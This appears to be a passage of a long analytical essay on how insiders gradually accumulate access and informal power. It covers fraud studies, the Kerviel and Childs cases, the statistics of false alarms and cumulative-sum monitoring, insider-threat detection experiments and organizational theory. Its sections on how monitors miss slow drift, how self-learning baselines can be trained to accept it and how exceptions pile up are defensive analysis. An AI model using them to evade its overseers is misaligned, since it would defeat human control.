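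The link between time and loss is much stronger in ACFE's data than in the 2012 study. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. Some link is inevitable, because a thief who keeps stealing takes more. The 2012 study probably understated the link because it had so few cases.

The long wait between hiring and fraud looks less typical in ACFE's larger collection of cases, where 55% of perpetrators had worked for the organization for five years or less when the fraud occurred. Median losses were higher for perpetrators with longer service, rising from $50,000 in the first year to $200,000 after ten years. A gradual growth of access could explain this, but so could promotion to jobs that involve more money.

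### Which cases reach researchers

A fraud enters these collections only if someone discovers it and the organization brings in an investigator or the police. Many organizations prefer to keep the matter private. Among organizations in the ACFE data that did not go to law enforcement, 51% considered internal discipline sufficient and 35% feared bad publicity. Cummings and colleagues note that prosecution is difficult, often costs more than the loss when the loss is small, and tends to end in a mild sentence.

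These filters distort the averages in opposite directions. Undiscovered frauds are missing, and they may include the longest ones, so the true average could be higher. But small frauds that firms handle quietly are also missing from court files, and ACFE asked each examiner only for the largest case, so the typical fraud may be shorter and less costly than the figures suggest. No one knows which effect is larger. Cummings and colleagues warn that the way they selected cases makes it hard to generalize to other insider frauds, and Randazzo and colleagues say that their study can't reveal anything about unreported cases.

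How a study selects its cases can even reverse a result. In the 2012 study, 44 of the 67 insiders were women, while 71% of ACFE's perpetrators were men. Cummings and colleagues suspected that their figure reflected the jobs women held in the organizations they studied, or that their sample included too many women.

None of the three studies includes a comparison group of honest employees with similar jobs, so they cannot show that long service or broad access makes fraud more likely. A warning sign common among fraudsters may be just as common among other employees. The figures on discovery cover only known frauds, so the finding that tips uncovered 43% of them does not mean that a fraud has a 43% chance of prompting a tip.

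Even perfect data on fraud would not show how long authorized accumulation goes unnoticed. The 32 months are measured from the first known crime to its detection, and authorized accumulation involves no crime to measure from. Customers also won't complain when Marta becomes the administrator of the approval software, as they would if their money disappeared. Her control might be discovered sooner than a fraud because nobody is hiding it, or later because nobody has a reason to look for it.

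Cummings and colleagues remark that they often see employees accumulate privileges over years without close examination until it is too late. Trzeciak (2013), in *Illicit Cyber Activity Involving Fraud*, a slide presentation of the same research, advises organizations to prevent this. Neither source reports how often this happened. The studies also leave open whether people sought access in order to steal or decided to steal after they had it. Individual cases are more useful here because they show the order of the steps.

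### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had made enormous hidden bets on the stock market, which cost it €4.9 billion. Kerviel knew how the bank's controls operated because he had previously worked in the middle office, which records and checks trades. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, makes it possible to distinguish what the bank authorized, what it tolerated and what it did not know about.

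Kerviel's job was to trade turbo warrants, securities that magnify gains and losses on a share or an index. From November 2004, he also bet on whether index futures and certain shares would rise or fall, closing these positions by the end of the day. This was not part of his job, and he was too junior for it, but his manager discussed the bets with him by email and let him continue. The inspectors found no formal record of any limit on the bets.

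In 2005, Kerviel went beyond any plausible authorization when he began to hold some bets overnight and enter fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so that his overall position looked balanced. That July, his manager noticed one uncovered position of about €10 million and gave him an informal reprimand, but missed the fictitious trades.

Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the desk without a direct manager for two and a half months. In March, Kerviel validated the earnings of his own main trading account. By the end of that month, he had built a €5.5 billion position in futures, although the limit for the whole desk was €125 million. His position reached €28 billion in June. He then closed it and built a new one, which reached €49 billion in January 2008.

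The new manager, who started in April 2007, checked that the desk stayed within its limit. On paper it always did, because the fictitious trades canceled out the real ones. But he did not regularly consult the database of the day's trades or the tool that explained where profits came from, either of which would have exposed the fraud, according to the inspectors.

Kerviel could deceive the bank without taking over anyone else's account. The inspectors identified 947 fictitious trades that he entered and then canceled before anyone had to confirm them. He also entered accounting corrections that hid his profits. By custom, only trading assistants made these corrections, but the software also let traders make them, so Kerviel had a privilege that his job did not require. The inspectors also found indications that an assistant whose role included checking his trades had helped him. They left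 that question to the courts, where only Kerviel stood trial.

Kerviel's trades set off 93 alerts, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, and the staff who asked about them accepted his explanations too readily. Yet the inspectors concluded that the control departments had generally followed their procedures, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*. Both can be true if a procedure requires staff to ask a question but not to verify the answer. Kerviel supported some of his answers with forged emails. Responsibility for the controls was also split between units, as *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* notes, which made it harder to see the alerts as a pattern. However, the count of 93 comes from looking back at one guilty trader. Staff at the time had no such list, and any alert system also produces false alarms about honest people.

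Kerviel's results gave his superiors stronger evidence. He declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, of which €25 million supposedly came from trading on the bank's own account. The inspectors calculated that the strategy he described could account for only about €3 million of this. None of his superiors asked for a detailed examination.

How much Kerviel's superiors knew remains in dispute. According to Mediapart, he admitted the fictitious trades but insisted that they were aware of his excesses, and they denied this to investigators. The inspectors sided with the superiors on the size of the bets and the methods of concealment, but they were investigating on behalf of a bank that had an interest in appearing careless rather than complicit. A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010.

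Kerviel's case is mostly one of abuse. The bank tolerated his early bets and left him unsupervised at a critical time, which resembles authorized accumulation. But the growth of his bets from millions to billions depended on false records, so an honest trader could not have done the same.

### Control gained through ordinary work

In another trading case, the insider held more of his control with his employer's permission. Randazzo and colleagues describe a currency trader who lost an investment bank over $600 million between 1997 and early 2002 while appearing to be one of its stars. He had developed much of the software the bank used to record, confirm and audit trades. His supervisor also ran the department that audited him. When the auditors raised concerns, they were told to stop, in case the trader became frustrated and quit.

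The bank had let a trader write its audit software and had put trading and auditing under one supervisor. The trader exceeded his authorization when he wrote the software to hide illegal trades. But even if he had written it honestly, he would have had the knowledge and position to change it later, and the auditors would still have reported to a supervisor who wanted to keep him.

Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, gained control in a similar way, without stealing anything. He built and ran much of FiberWAN, the network that connected the city's offices, and his job included designing it, configuring its equipment and keeping the passwords. As others left the work to him, he became the only person able to administer its core. He also configured equipment so that nobody could easily recover the passwords. An engineer can defend this as a security measure, but it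 made the city more dependent on him.

His authorization clearly ended in July 2008, when his superiors reassigned him and asked for the passwords. He refused to give them working ones, and the police arrested him. The network kept running, but the city could not administer it for days. Later that month, he gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, from jail. In 2010, a jury convicted him of a felony for denying the city access to its own system, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

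Childs's crime was his refusal, which the city knew about at once, so the time to detection would be close to zero by the 2012 study's measure for fraud. But the control that made the refusal so serious had grown over years of ordinary work. ACFE lists unwillingness to share duties as a warning sign and found it, or other "control issues", in 12% of its fraud cases. In an engineer who isn't stealing, the same behavior can easily pass for dedication. The city could have discovered its dependence on Childs much earlier by asking a second engineer to log in.

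## Checks that can detect slow accumulation

Asking a second engineer to log in works when an employer already knows which employee to worry about. An employer with thousands of staff usually doesn't know, so it needs software that identifies such employees or procedures that apply to everyone.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 5 of a company's 10,000 employees are doing harm. Its detection software flags all 5, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,995, or about 100 people. Only about 1 in 21 of the people it flags is therefore doing harm. Most people would expect a higher proportion because they forget how few employees are doing harm, a mistake that statisticians call the *base-rate fallacy*.

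Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that watches for intruders and abusive insiders. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, in which the vertical bar means "given":

```
P(harm | alarm) = P(harm) × P(alarm | harm)
   ÷ [ P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) + P(no harm) × P(alarm | no harm) ]
```

For the company above, this is 0.0005 × 1 ÷ (0.0005 × 1 + 0.9995 × 0.01), or about 0.048. The false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate because honest employees add twenty times as much to the denominator as harmful ones. Missing two of the five culprits would lower the share of alarms that are real to 1 in 34, while catching all five and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the honest staff would raise it to 1 in 3.

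Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer in that position to stop responding to alarms at all. Research in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

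His numbers were assumptions, but later measurements look no better. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business justification. An alert about Marta would probably fall into this group, since her manager could justify everything she did.

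The study of cloud applications found that excess access is common, so if a company looked for excess access instead of harm, most of its alarms would be correct. But there would be many alarms, and the company would have little idea which ones mattered.

Repeating a test produces more false alarms. If the company runs its software monthly and the errors are independent, the software will wrongly flag about 1,100 honest employees at least once in a year. One response is to wait for more evidence before acting on a signal, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models an employer that plants decoys and accuses someone only after enough suspicious contacts. Requiring more evidence reduces false accusations if nothing else changes, but the advantage can disappear once the employer adjusts the number of decoys and the length of monitoring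 to catch the same share of malicious insiders.

### Adding up small deviations

The *cumulative sum test*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, is a more precise way to combine weak evidence over time. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, gives the version that looks for increases:

```
S(t) = max(0, S(t-1) + x(t) - k)
alarm when S(t) > h
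```

Here x(t) is the latest reading's distance from the normal level in standard deviations, a measure of how much readings usually vary. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary variation from adding up. The sum never goes below zero, so a quiet year cannot offset a later increase. The threshold h sets how large the sum must be to raise an alarm.

Suppose the readings are the number of payment records an employee changes each week, and k is 0.25. Four readings of 0.6, 0.9, −0.2 and 1.1 take the sum from 0 to 0.35, 1.00, 0.55 and 1.40. No single week is unusual, but the sum rises overall. A very quiet week with a reading of −2 would return it to zero.

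A cumulative test can detect a small, lasting rise much sooner than an alarm that goes off whenever a single reading exceeds 3. For someone whose work has not changed, the single-reading alarm goes off about every 740 weeks, and a cumulative test with k = 0.25 and h = 8 has almost the same false-alarm rate. If the person's average then rises by 0.5 and stays there, the cumulative test takes about 29 weeks to detect the change, while the single-reading alarm takes about 160 because a reading above 3 is still rare.

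These figures for the cumulative test come from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) adopts mainly because it is simple. The average number of readings before an alarm is:

```
[ exp(2a(h + 1.166)) - 2a(h + 1.166) - 1 ] ÷ 2a²
```

Here a equals k minus the size of the shift. With no shift, a is 0.25 and the formula gives 738. With a shift of 0.5, a is −0.25 and it gives 29.

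A false alarm every 740 weeks sounds rare, but a company that monitors 10,000 people this way will have about 14 every week. It could raise h until it expects only one a week across the whole staff, which makes detection slower. The cumulative test loses much less from this than the single-reading rule does:

| Rule | Average weeks between false alarms, per person | Average weeks to detect a lasting shift of 0.5 |
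|---|---|---|
| Any reading above 3 | 740 | 160 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 8 | 740 | 29 |
| Any reading above 3.72 | 10,000 | 1,560 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 13.1 | 10,000 | 49 |

The comparison assumes that the readings are independent and normally distributed, and that their normal level and standard deviation are known. It also assumes a sudden, lasting shift whose size the company guessed correctly, since k works best when set to half that size. The single-reading rule is better at catching large, abrupt changes, so Bourazas recommends running both.

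Office work violates the assumption of independence, because busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. In one of Bourazas's examples, a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 when half of each deviation carries over to the next reading. Analysts can reduce the problem by predicting each reading from the previous ones and testing only the prediction errors, but they still need enough ordinary data to make the predictions.

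### When the baseline moves

The test also needs a fixed baseline, but many monitoring systems keep updating theirs from recent behavior. Suppose an employee's activity grows by 0.02 standard deviations a week, and the software compares each week with the average of the previous 12. That average is about six and a half weeks out of date, so the measured excess stays at about 0.13. This is below the allowance of 0.25, so the sum keeps falling back toward zero, and any alarm would be mostly due to chance. After two years, the employee's activity has risen by more than 2 standard deviations. With a baseline fixed at the start, the measured excess would keep growing, and the test would typically give an alarm in about 40 weeks.

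Relearning can also hide a sudden change. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) shows that when a cumulative test continually updates its average, its results will eventually look normal again after a change, so users need to act as soon as they get a signal. Axelsson warned that an attacker could exploit the same weakness by training a self-learning system to classify his behavior as normal.

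Freezing the baseline also has a drawback, because people's jobs change. If Marta's firm compared all her later work with her first three months, it would get an alarm soon after she began covering for her colleague. Her manager would explain the reason, and someone would reset the baseline or tell the software to ignore her payment entries.

Such exceptions can accumulate, as privileges can. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in computer logs. In one case, a rule for detecting the deletion of important scheduled tasks gave false alarms whenever Microsoft's antivirus program was upgrading. A maintainer fixed this by exempting every deletion by a machine's own account. The exemption has no expiry date and covers much more than antivirus upgrades.

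Across the collection, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular technique, so maintainers do not seem to have revisited the riskiest ones first. Someone is responsible for adding an exception when the noise appears, but no one is responsible for removing it later. The study covers a shared public collection, and companies may manage their own rules better or worse.

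### Testing detectors on a real company

Researchers rarely get to test insider detection on real employees. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an exception, a system called PRODIGAL, funded by a US defense research program. The researchers had records of what about 5,500 people at an unnamed company did on their work computers, some 5.5 million actions a day, including logins, emails, file copying and printing.

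The PRODIGAL researchers treated all the real activity as innocent. A separate team led by CERT then invented insiders based on past cases and added their actions to the records of real employees. In September 2012, the team added hostile activity to 98 of roughly 120,000 *user-days* (one user-day is one person's activity on one day). In the main plot, three people conspired to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their results.

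Their best general method scored 0.979 on a common measure of accuracy, the probability that the method ranks a random hostile day as more suspicious than a random innocent one. This sounds close to perfect, but an analyst has time only for the top of the list. In September, the same method scored 0.970 and put just 2 of the 98 hostile days in its top 50. Another detector, designed to find an ambitious leader recruiting colleagues to steal information, scored only 0.806 but was far more useful to a busy analyst:

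| User-days the analyst examines | Hostile days found by the general method | Hostile days found by the "ambitious leader" detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 500 | 3 | 43 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

The specialized detector did well because the planted plot resembled one its designers had anticipated. It missed 33 of the hostile days because they did not fit its assumptions.

Another PRODIGAL result supports looking at combinations of behavior. When the researchers removed the 29 measurements that seemed least informative on their own, the general method's score fell from 0.970 to 0.793. An analyst who watched only a few obvious warning signs would have missed the evidence that came from combining the weaker ones.

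*Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to eight months and 13 kinds of plot. The best detector changed from month to month, and the researchers could identify it only afterwards. Combining the rankings of many detectors gave at least 90% of the best one's score every month. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 months and reports that the combination performed within 5% of the best individual detectors.

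We can learn little about slow accumulation from these experiments, because Young and colleagues limited each plot to one month. They chose that limit because CERT had found that two-thirds of known insider scenarios take less than a month. But the frauds in the 2012 finance study lasted almost 32 months on average, and Marta's access grew over nearly two years. Young and colleagues also warn that insiders who change gradually can create a baseline that makes their behavior look normal.

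### What recent experiments add

Most recent research uses simulated companies, because real ones rarely share records of their employees. The most popular data, from CERT, has little variety. One widely used version contains 70 insiders who act out just three scenarios, according to *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026). A detector can do well on that version by learning to recognize those three scenarios.

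Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, tested how well such learning transfers. They used language models to play the employees, including some attackers, of three small organizations, and recorded a month of simulated work. Five security experts rated the realism of these records at 4.20 out of 5, and CERT's at 1.78. Four detection methods had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT's data, but between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks detected.

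The results were much worse when Yu and colleagues trained the methods on CERT's data and tested them on the new records. Three of the four methods flagged everything as an attack. 30% of their alarms were still correct, because attacks made up 30% of the test. In a company with 5 harmful employees among 10,000, flagging everyone would be correct 0.05% of the time. The experiment shows that the detectors depend heavily on their training data, but it doesn't show how they would perform in a real office, because the new records are also simulated.

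In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) gave ten language models the records of another simulated company, in which 106 of 2,904 entries were signs of three insiders. Some models with equally accurate final verdicts differed by a factor of about 100 in how often they raised false alarms. One insider copied files, compressed them and moved them out over consecutive days, so software that examined each day separately could not detect the whole sequence. Flynt's models read seven days at a time, and Marta's two years would span more than a hundred such periods.

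Lengthening the observation period alone may not help. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, note that longer periods give more context but dilute rare events with long stretches of normal activity or inactivity. In their experiments on CERT's data, the presence of unusual activity was the main sign of a short attack, while the amount of activity became useful for detecting longer ones. Adding noise made the amount less reliable.

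Beadles and Cain chose the weights for these two signals that gave the best result on the test data. A company could not do this before an attack. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that tuning on test data gives a detector information it would not have in use. Small tests are another problem. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used 385 simulated log messages, only four of them hostile, so missing one hostile message would lower the detection rate by 25 percentage points.

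All these experiments test whether the software can find planted careless or hostile acts. Someone who only accepts the rights a manager offers would count as an ordinary employee in every one of them, and flagging that person would count as an error.

### Procedures that apply to everyone

Procedural checks don't require anyone to guess who is dangerous. In an *access review*, managers periodically confirm or withdraw each person's rights. This can remove rights that people no longer need, but the reviewer is often the person who granted the rights and remembers a reason for each. The work is also tedious. If 10,000 employees have 50 rights each and managers spend ten seconds on each right, one review takes nearly 1,400 hours, and managers under that pressure tend to approve everything.

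*Expiring rights* end unless someone renews them, so access can lapse even when removing it is nobody's job. Marta would have lost her leftover right to enter payments, but her manager would probably have renewed her right to approve small ones. Expiry also interrupts work when people forget to renew access they need, and if renewal requests are frequent, approving them can become as automatic as the reviews.

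*Job rotation* moves people between posts, and *compulsory leave* makes them hand over their work for a while. Both give a second person a chance to notice concealed problems, and they reveal tasks that only one employee can do. US banking regulators have long advised banks to require employees in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks away. Kerviel, whose fictitious trades needed constant attention, took hardly any leave in 2007.

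In ACFE's surveys, frauds have repeatedly ended sooner and cost less in organizations that use rotation or compulsory leave. This is some evidence that these measures work, but organizations that use them usually have other controls too, and the surveys include only discovered frauds. Rotation also takes training time and reduces expertise. Both measures can also add to the access people accumulate. Marta got the right to enter payments because a colleague was on leave, and frequent job changes make privilege creep more likely.

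Other rules restrict what people can do with their rights. In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson proposed a model based on commercial bookkeeping. Users can change important data only through approved procedures, and the system records which person may run which procedure on which data. Those who approve these combinations must assign conflicting duties to different people, and they may not run the procedures themselves. This last rule would have stopped Marta in month nineteen, because she could not have both used the payment software and administered it. However, the firm would have needed another administrator, who would have known the process less well.

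The two-person rule already makes a clerk's permission depend on who performed the earlier step. David Brewer and Michael Nash built their 1989 model around this kind of dependence on past actions. They designed it for consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any company. After reading one bank's confidential files, the consultant can return to that bank or read an oil company's files, but can no longer read a rival bank's. A request that would be allowed on Monday can therefore be refused on Tuesday, even though nobody has changed the consultant's recorded rights.

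Marta's firm could adapt this by barring anyone who creates or edits a supplier's record from ever approving payments to that supplier. Two clerks could each do both jobs, but for different suppliers. The firm would need a complete history of their actions and enough staff that someone else could step in when the rule blocks a clerk. In Brewer and Nash's model, serving five competing banks takes at least five consultants. The clerks could still collude, and the rule wouldn't change what Marta knows or how much the auditors rely on her report. Both models specify what a system should forbid, without providing evidence of how much harm this prevents in practice.

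### Inspection and complaints

All these procedures cost money even when nothing is wrong, so organizations are tempted to wait until somebody complains. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) examines this choice in the US Congress, which supervises a huge executive branch, and distinguishes "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, looking for violations. With fire alarms, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, object to them and seek a remedy, and it responds when they object.

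They argued that holding few routine inspections did not mean Congress had abandoned oversight. Fire alarms take less work for legislators, since other people do the watching, and they direct attention to problems that voters care about. With patrols, legislators spend much of their time on agencies that are behaving well and can miss violations outside the sample. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought, so the contrast between fire alarms and routine inspection may be less sharp in practice.

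Complaints work well against fraud, where tips are the main source of discovery. A complaint requires someone who notices a harm, knows where to report it and has a reason to bother. Marta's growing control gives nobody a reason to complain, so a complaint might come only after she misused that control. The firm would need routine inspections to detect its growth earlier. Its auditors regularly inspect payments, but they begin with the monthly report she compiles.

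## Power that comes from a position rather than from permissions

The auditors start from Marta's report because somebody once asked her to write it and she does it well. No list of her privileges shows that they rely on it. But if she left a supplier out, the auditors might never look at that supplier, and withdrawing her right to approve payments wouldn't change this.

A list of permissions covers what a person may do to files and machines, but not what other people do because they rely on that person. *The Construct Validation of the Measurement of Individual Power in Organizations* (Rubin, 1990) defined power as the ability to intentionally influence what others decide, do or think, and traced it to both authority and dependence. Authority usually leaves a record, such as a job description or an entry in the access matrix, but dependence can develop without anyone granting anything.

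### Officials who know more than their masters

*Bureaucracy*, an early twentieth-century essay by the German sociologist Max Weber, describes officials who work full time, have specialist training, follow general rules and keep written files. They serve a master, who may be a monarch, a parliament or the voters. Weber argued that the master is always an amateur facing experts, even when the master has the right to dismiss them.

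Officials increase this advantage by keeping what they know to themselves. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended the "office secret" far beyond such cases. They resist a parliament's attempts to investigate for itself, since a badly informed parliament can't do much to them. Frederick the Great of Prussia had about as much formal power as a ruler can have, yet when he decreed the abolition of serfdom, his officials ignored the decrees as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber thought a constitutional king often had more influence over the administration than an absolute one, because public criticism gave him a source of information besides his own officials.

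*Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) treats Weber's model as an *ideal type*, a deliberately simplified picture to compare real cases with, and warns against reading it as a description of real offices or as advice on how to run them. Weber doubted that being needed makes people powerful, because slave economies could not function without slaves, who had no power. He also observed that a ruler can easily replace an awkward official when plenty of others want promotion, and that a conqueror can keep a country's administration running by changing only the people at the top.

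*Organizational power and the information services department* gives a modern example of the same gap. Other departments depended on the staff who ran their computer systems, but the study unexpectedly found that these staff had a reputation for having little power.

Officials' power seems to depend on whether the master has an alternative to relying on them. Rulers tried to create one by setting up councils in which experts had to argue in front of each other. Weber thought businesses could also resist officials because they knew their trade better. They had more reason to get the facts right, since a miscalculation could bankrupt a firm, while an official lost nothing by getting a statistic wrong.

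### Secretaries, attendants and repairmen

People near the bottom of an organization can have this kind of power too. In 1962, the American sociologist David Mechanic attributed the influence of secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates to their control over access to people, information and "instrumentalities", meaning equipment, money and other resources. A secretary, for example, may decide who gets to see the director. Such people gain more power the longer they stay, the more central their position and the harder they are to replace. Effort and interest also help, because superiors are glad to hand over work they find tedious.

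One of Mechanic's examples came from the sociologist Thomas Scheff's study of a state mental hospital. The ward physicians stayed only briefly and had a lot of administrative work, which they disliked. The attendants took on some of this work, and in return the physicians gave them more say over the patients. If a physician broke the bargain, the attendants withheld information and stopped shielding the physician from a ward full of people demanding attention. The attendants defeated a reform that the hospital's leaders wanted.

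The best-known case is the French state tobacco monopoly. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the sociologist Michel Crozier's 1964 book on bureaucracy, describes how rules settled almost everything there. Seniority determined who got which job, even among executives. Supervisors could not reward or punish anyone, so they did little more than check that people followed the rules.

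The rules could not determine when a machine would break down. When one stopped, production workers lost output or had to work harder to catch up, and only the maintenance workers could repair it. The maintenance workers kept it that way. They taught each other by word of mouth, the machines' plans and instructions disappeared from the plants, and an operator who tried to fix her own machine got into trouble with them. The maintenance workers had no formal authority over the operators or the shop supervisors, but both groups had to stay on good terms with them. Crozier found the supervisors so discouraged that most had no strong opinions about their work and took no pride in it.

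Crozier concluded that people who control a source of uncertainty have power over those it affects, and more so when other such sources are rare. Stricter rules can therefore give more power to people whose work they don't cover. Their colleagues resent the privilege and demand more rules, which remove other uncertainties and make the remaining one more valuable. If Marta's firm prescribed every detail of how employees handle payments, the person who could restart the approval software after a crash would become more important.

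Crozier acknowledged that his evidence was specifically French. It came from the monopoly and one clerical agency, both unusually rigid. In a looser organization, a manager might have hired an outside mechanic.

Information is also easier to control when others are uncertain. *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972) followed a gatekeeper who filtered the information an organization received while deciding on an innovation. It argued that such decisions offer more opportunities for filtering than routine ones. When Marta's firm chose its approval software, a manager who had never bought such software could not have known what a summary of the options left out.

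### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turns Weber's point about expertise into a mathematical model. *Formal authority* is the recognized right to decide. *Real authority* is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the formal right.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects or do nothing. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, so neither will pick one blindly. The superior learns enough to choose with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Only the superior has the right to decide. There are three possible results:

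```
Superior knows enough and decides:              E
Superior does not, subordinate does:            (1 - E) × e
Neither knows enough, and nothing happens:      (1 - E) × (1 - e)
```

In the second case, the superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority. This happens 10% of the time when E = 0.8 and e = 0.5, and about 86% of the time when E = 0.1 and e = 0.95. In both examples, the organization chart is the same and the superior signs every decision.

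E and e depend on how much effort the two people put into learning. Let B be the superior's profit from her favorite project and b the subordinate's benefit from his. If he gets his favorite, she can expect only a fraction α of B. In a simple version of the model, α is the probability that they both want the same project. Each keeps learning until a little more would cost as much as it is worth:

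```
Superior:      (1 - αe) × B = cost of a little more learning
Subordinate:   (1 - E) × b  = cost of a little more learning
```

A superior investigates less when the subordinate shares his interests or is well informed. The subordinate investigates more when the superior is less likely to overrule him. These responses reinforce each other, so a small change in the superior's workload can greatly change who decides.

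A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose learning costs the superior kBE²/2, where k is higher the busier she is, and costs the subordinate be²/2. The two conditions then give e = 1 − E and E = (1 − α)/(k − α). The table uses k = 1.25 for a superior with time to spare and k = 3 for an overloaded one:

| Superior's workload and chance that both want the same project | E | e | Subordinate decides | Subordinate gets a project the superior would not have chosen |
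|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to spare, 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 11% | 6% |
| Overloaded, 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 64% | 32% |
| Time to spare, 90% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 51% | 5% |
| Overloaded, 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 91% | 9% |

Overload shifts decisions to the subordinate in both pairs of rows. Agreement also shifts them, but it makes the shift matter less. In the last row, the subordinate makes nine decisions in ten, but the superior would have chosen differently in only about one in eleven.

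Approving a proposal without understanding it can be the right choice, because approval yields αB on average and rejection yields nothing. A superior can even benefit from being too busy to check. In the first two rows, the superior's expected payoff after the cost of learning rises slightly with overload, from 0.44B to 0.46B, because the subordinate's extra effort outweighs the lost control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm always gives its managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. A manager with time to spare would be tempted to interfere, and subordinates who expected this would make less effort.

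Urgency has a similar effect to overload, since a superior close to a deadline has time for only a brief check. Having several superiors can also help the subordinate if each leaves the checking to the others.

The model also offers an explanation for why Weber's officials are secretive. A subordinate may know something that would make it easier for the superior to investigate. If he shares it, the superior is more likely to make the decision, which helps the subordinate only if the superior's favorite project suits him well enough. If their interests are far apart, he does better by keeping quiet, even if he has no general desire for power.

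The case for trusting a better-informed subordinate assumes that his favorite project is, on average, worth something to the superior. If he might propose a harmful one, Aghion and Tirole note, she can insist on evidence that it is harmless before approving it. They also distinguish their model from models of embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking simply improves behavior. Kerviel's managers could not have defended their inattention as a way to encourage his initiative. The model also treats α as known, but Marta's manager has to estimate it, partly from reports that Marta writes.

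### J. Edgar Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, under eight presidents. He reported to the attorney general, and any of those presidents could have dismissed him. *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, part of the Church Committee's 1976 Senate report on the intelligence agencies, describes how his control of information strengthened the Bureau's position.

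Much of this consisted of favors. Presidents and their aides asked the Bureau for "name checks", searches of its existing files on a person. In 1940, the Bureau complied with Franklin Roosevelt's request to file the names of people who had sent the White House critical telegrams. Lyndon Johnson's staff asked about senators, journalists and ordinary citizens who opposed the Vietnam War. The checks could be very damaging because the Bureau passed on old allegations without investigating whether they were true.

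Hoover also sent information that nobody had requested. He sent Harry Truman's staff a report on a former Roosevelt aide who was trying to influence appointments, and he sent Dwight Eisenhower's staff the advance text of a labor leader's speech. Francis Biddle, Roosevelt's attorney general and therefore Hoover's superior, admitted in his memoirs that he enjoyed Hoover's stories about the private weaknesses of other cabinet members. The committee found no partisan pattern in these favors, which helped the Bureau whichever party was in power.

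FBI staff routinely prepared memoranda on newly elected governors and members of Congress, using public sources and whatever else was in the Bureau's files. The official in charge said one use of the memoranda was "selling" hostile members on liking the FBI. In the mid-1960s, when a Senate subcommittee considered investigating the Bureau's electronic eavesdropping, agents compiled special memoranda on all six subcommittee members, according to Time magazine.

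Hoover did not need to threaten anyone, because members of Congress widely believed that the Bureau had information on each of them. A member who didn't know what was in the file had to allow for the worst. In 1971, Hale Boggs, the Democratic majority leader in the House, told his colleagues that fear of surveillance could restrict a politician's freedom as effectively as surveillance itself.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior defers to a subordinate who knows more about the projects. Presidents relied on Hoover in roughly that way for information about their opponents, but his power went beyond the model because politicians also had to consider what he knew about them. That gave them a reason to leave him in his job even if they thought someone else would do it better.

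A list of the Bureau's legal powers would not have shown this. The Bureau kept files and sent memoranda to the White House as an ordinary part of its work. Thomas Bishop, a former assistant director, told the committee that no law or Justice Department policy had forbidden giving the White House what was in the files. But Hoover's power also grew through steps that were not permitted. The Church Committee also found that intelligence agencies often ran programs without proper authorization or against express orders, and that many abuses ended only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

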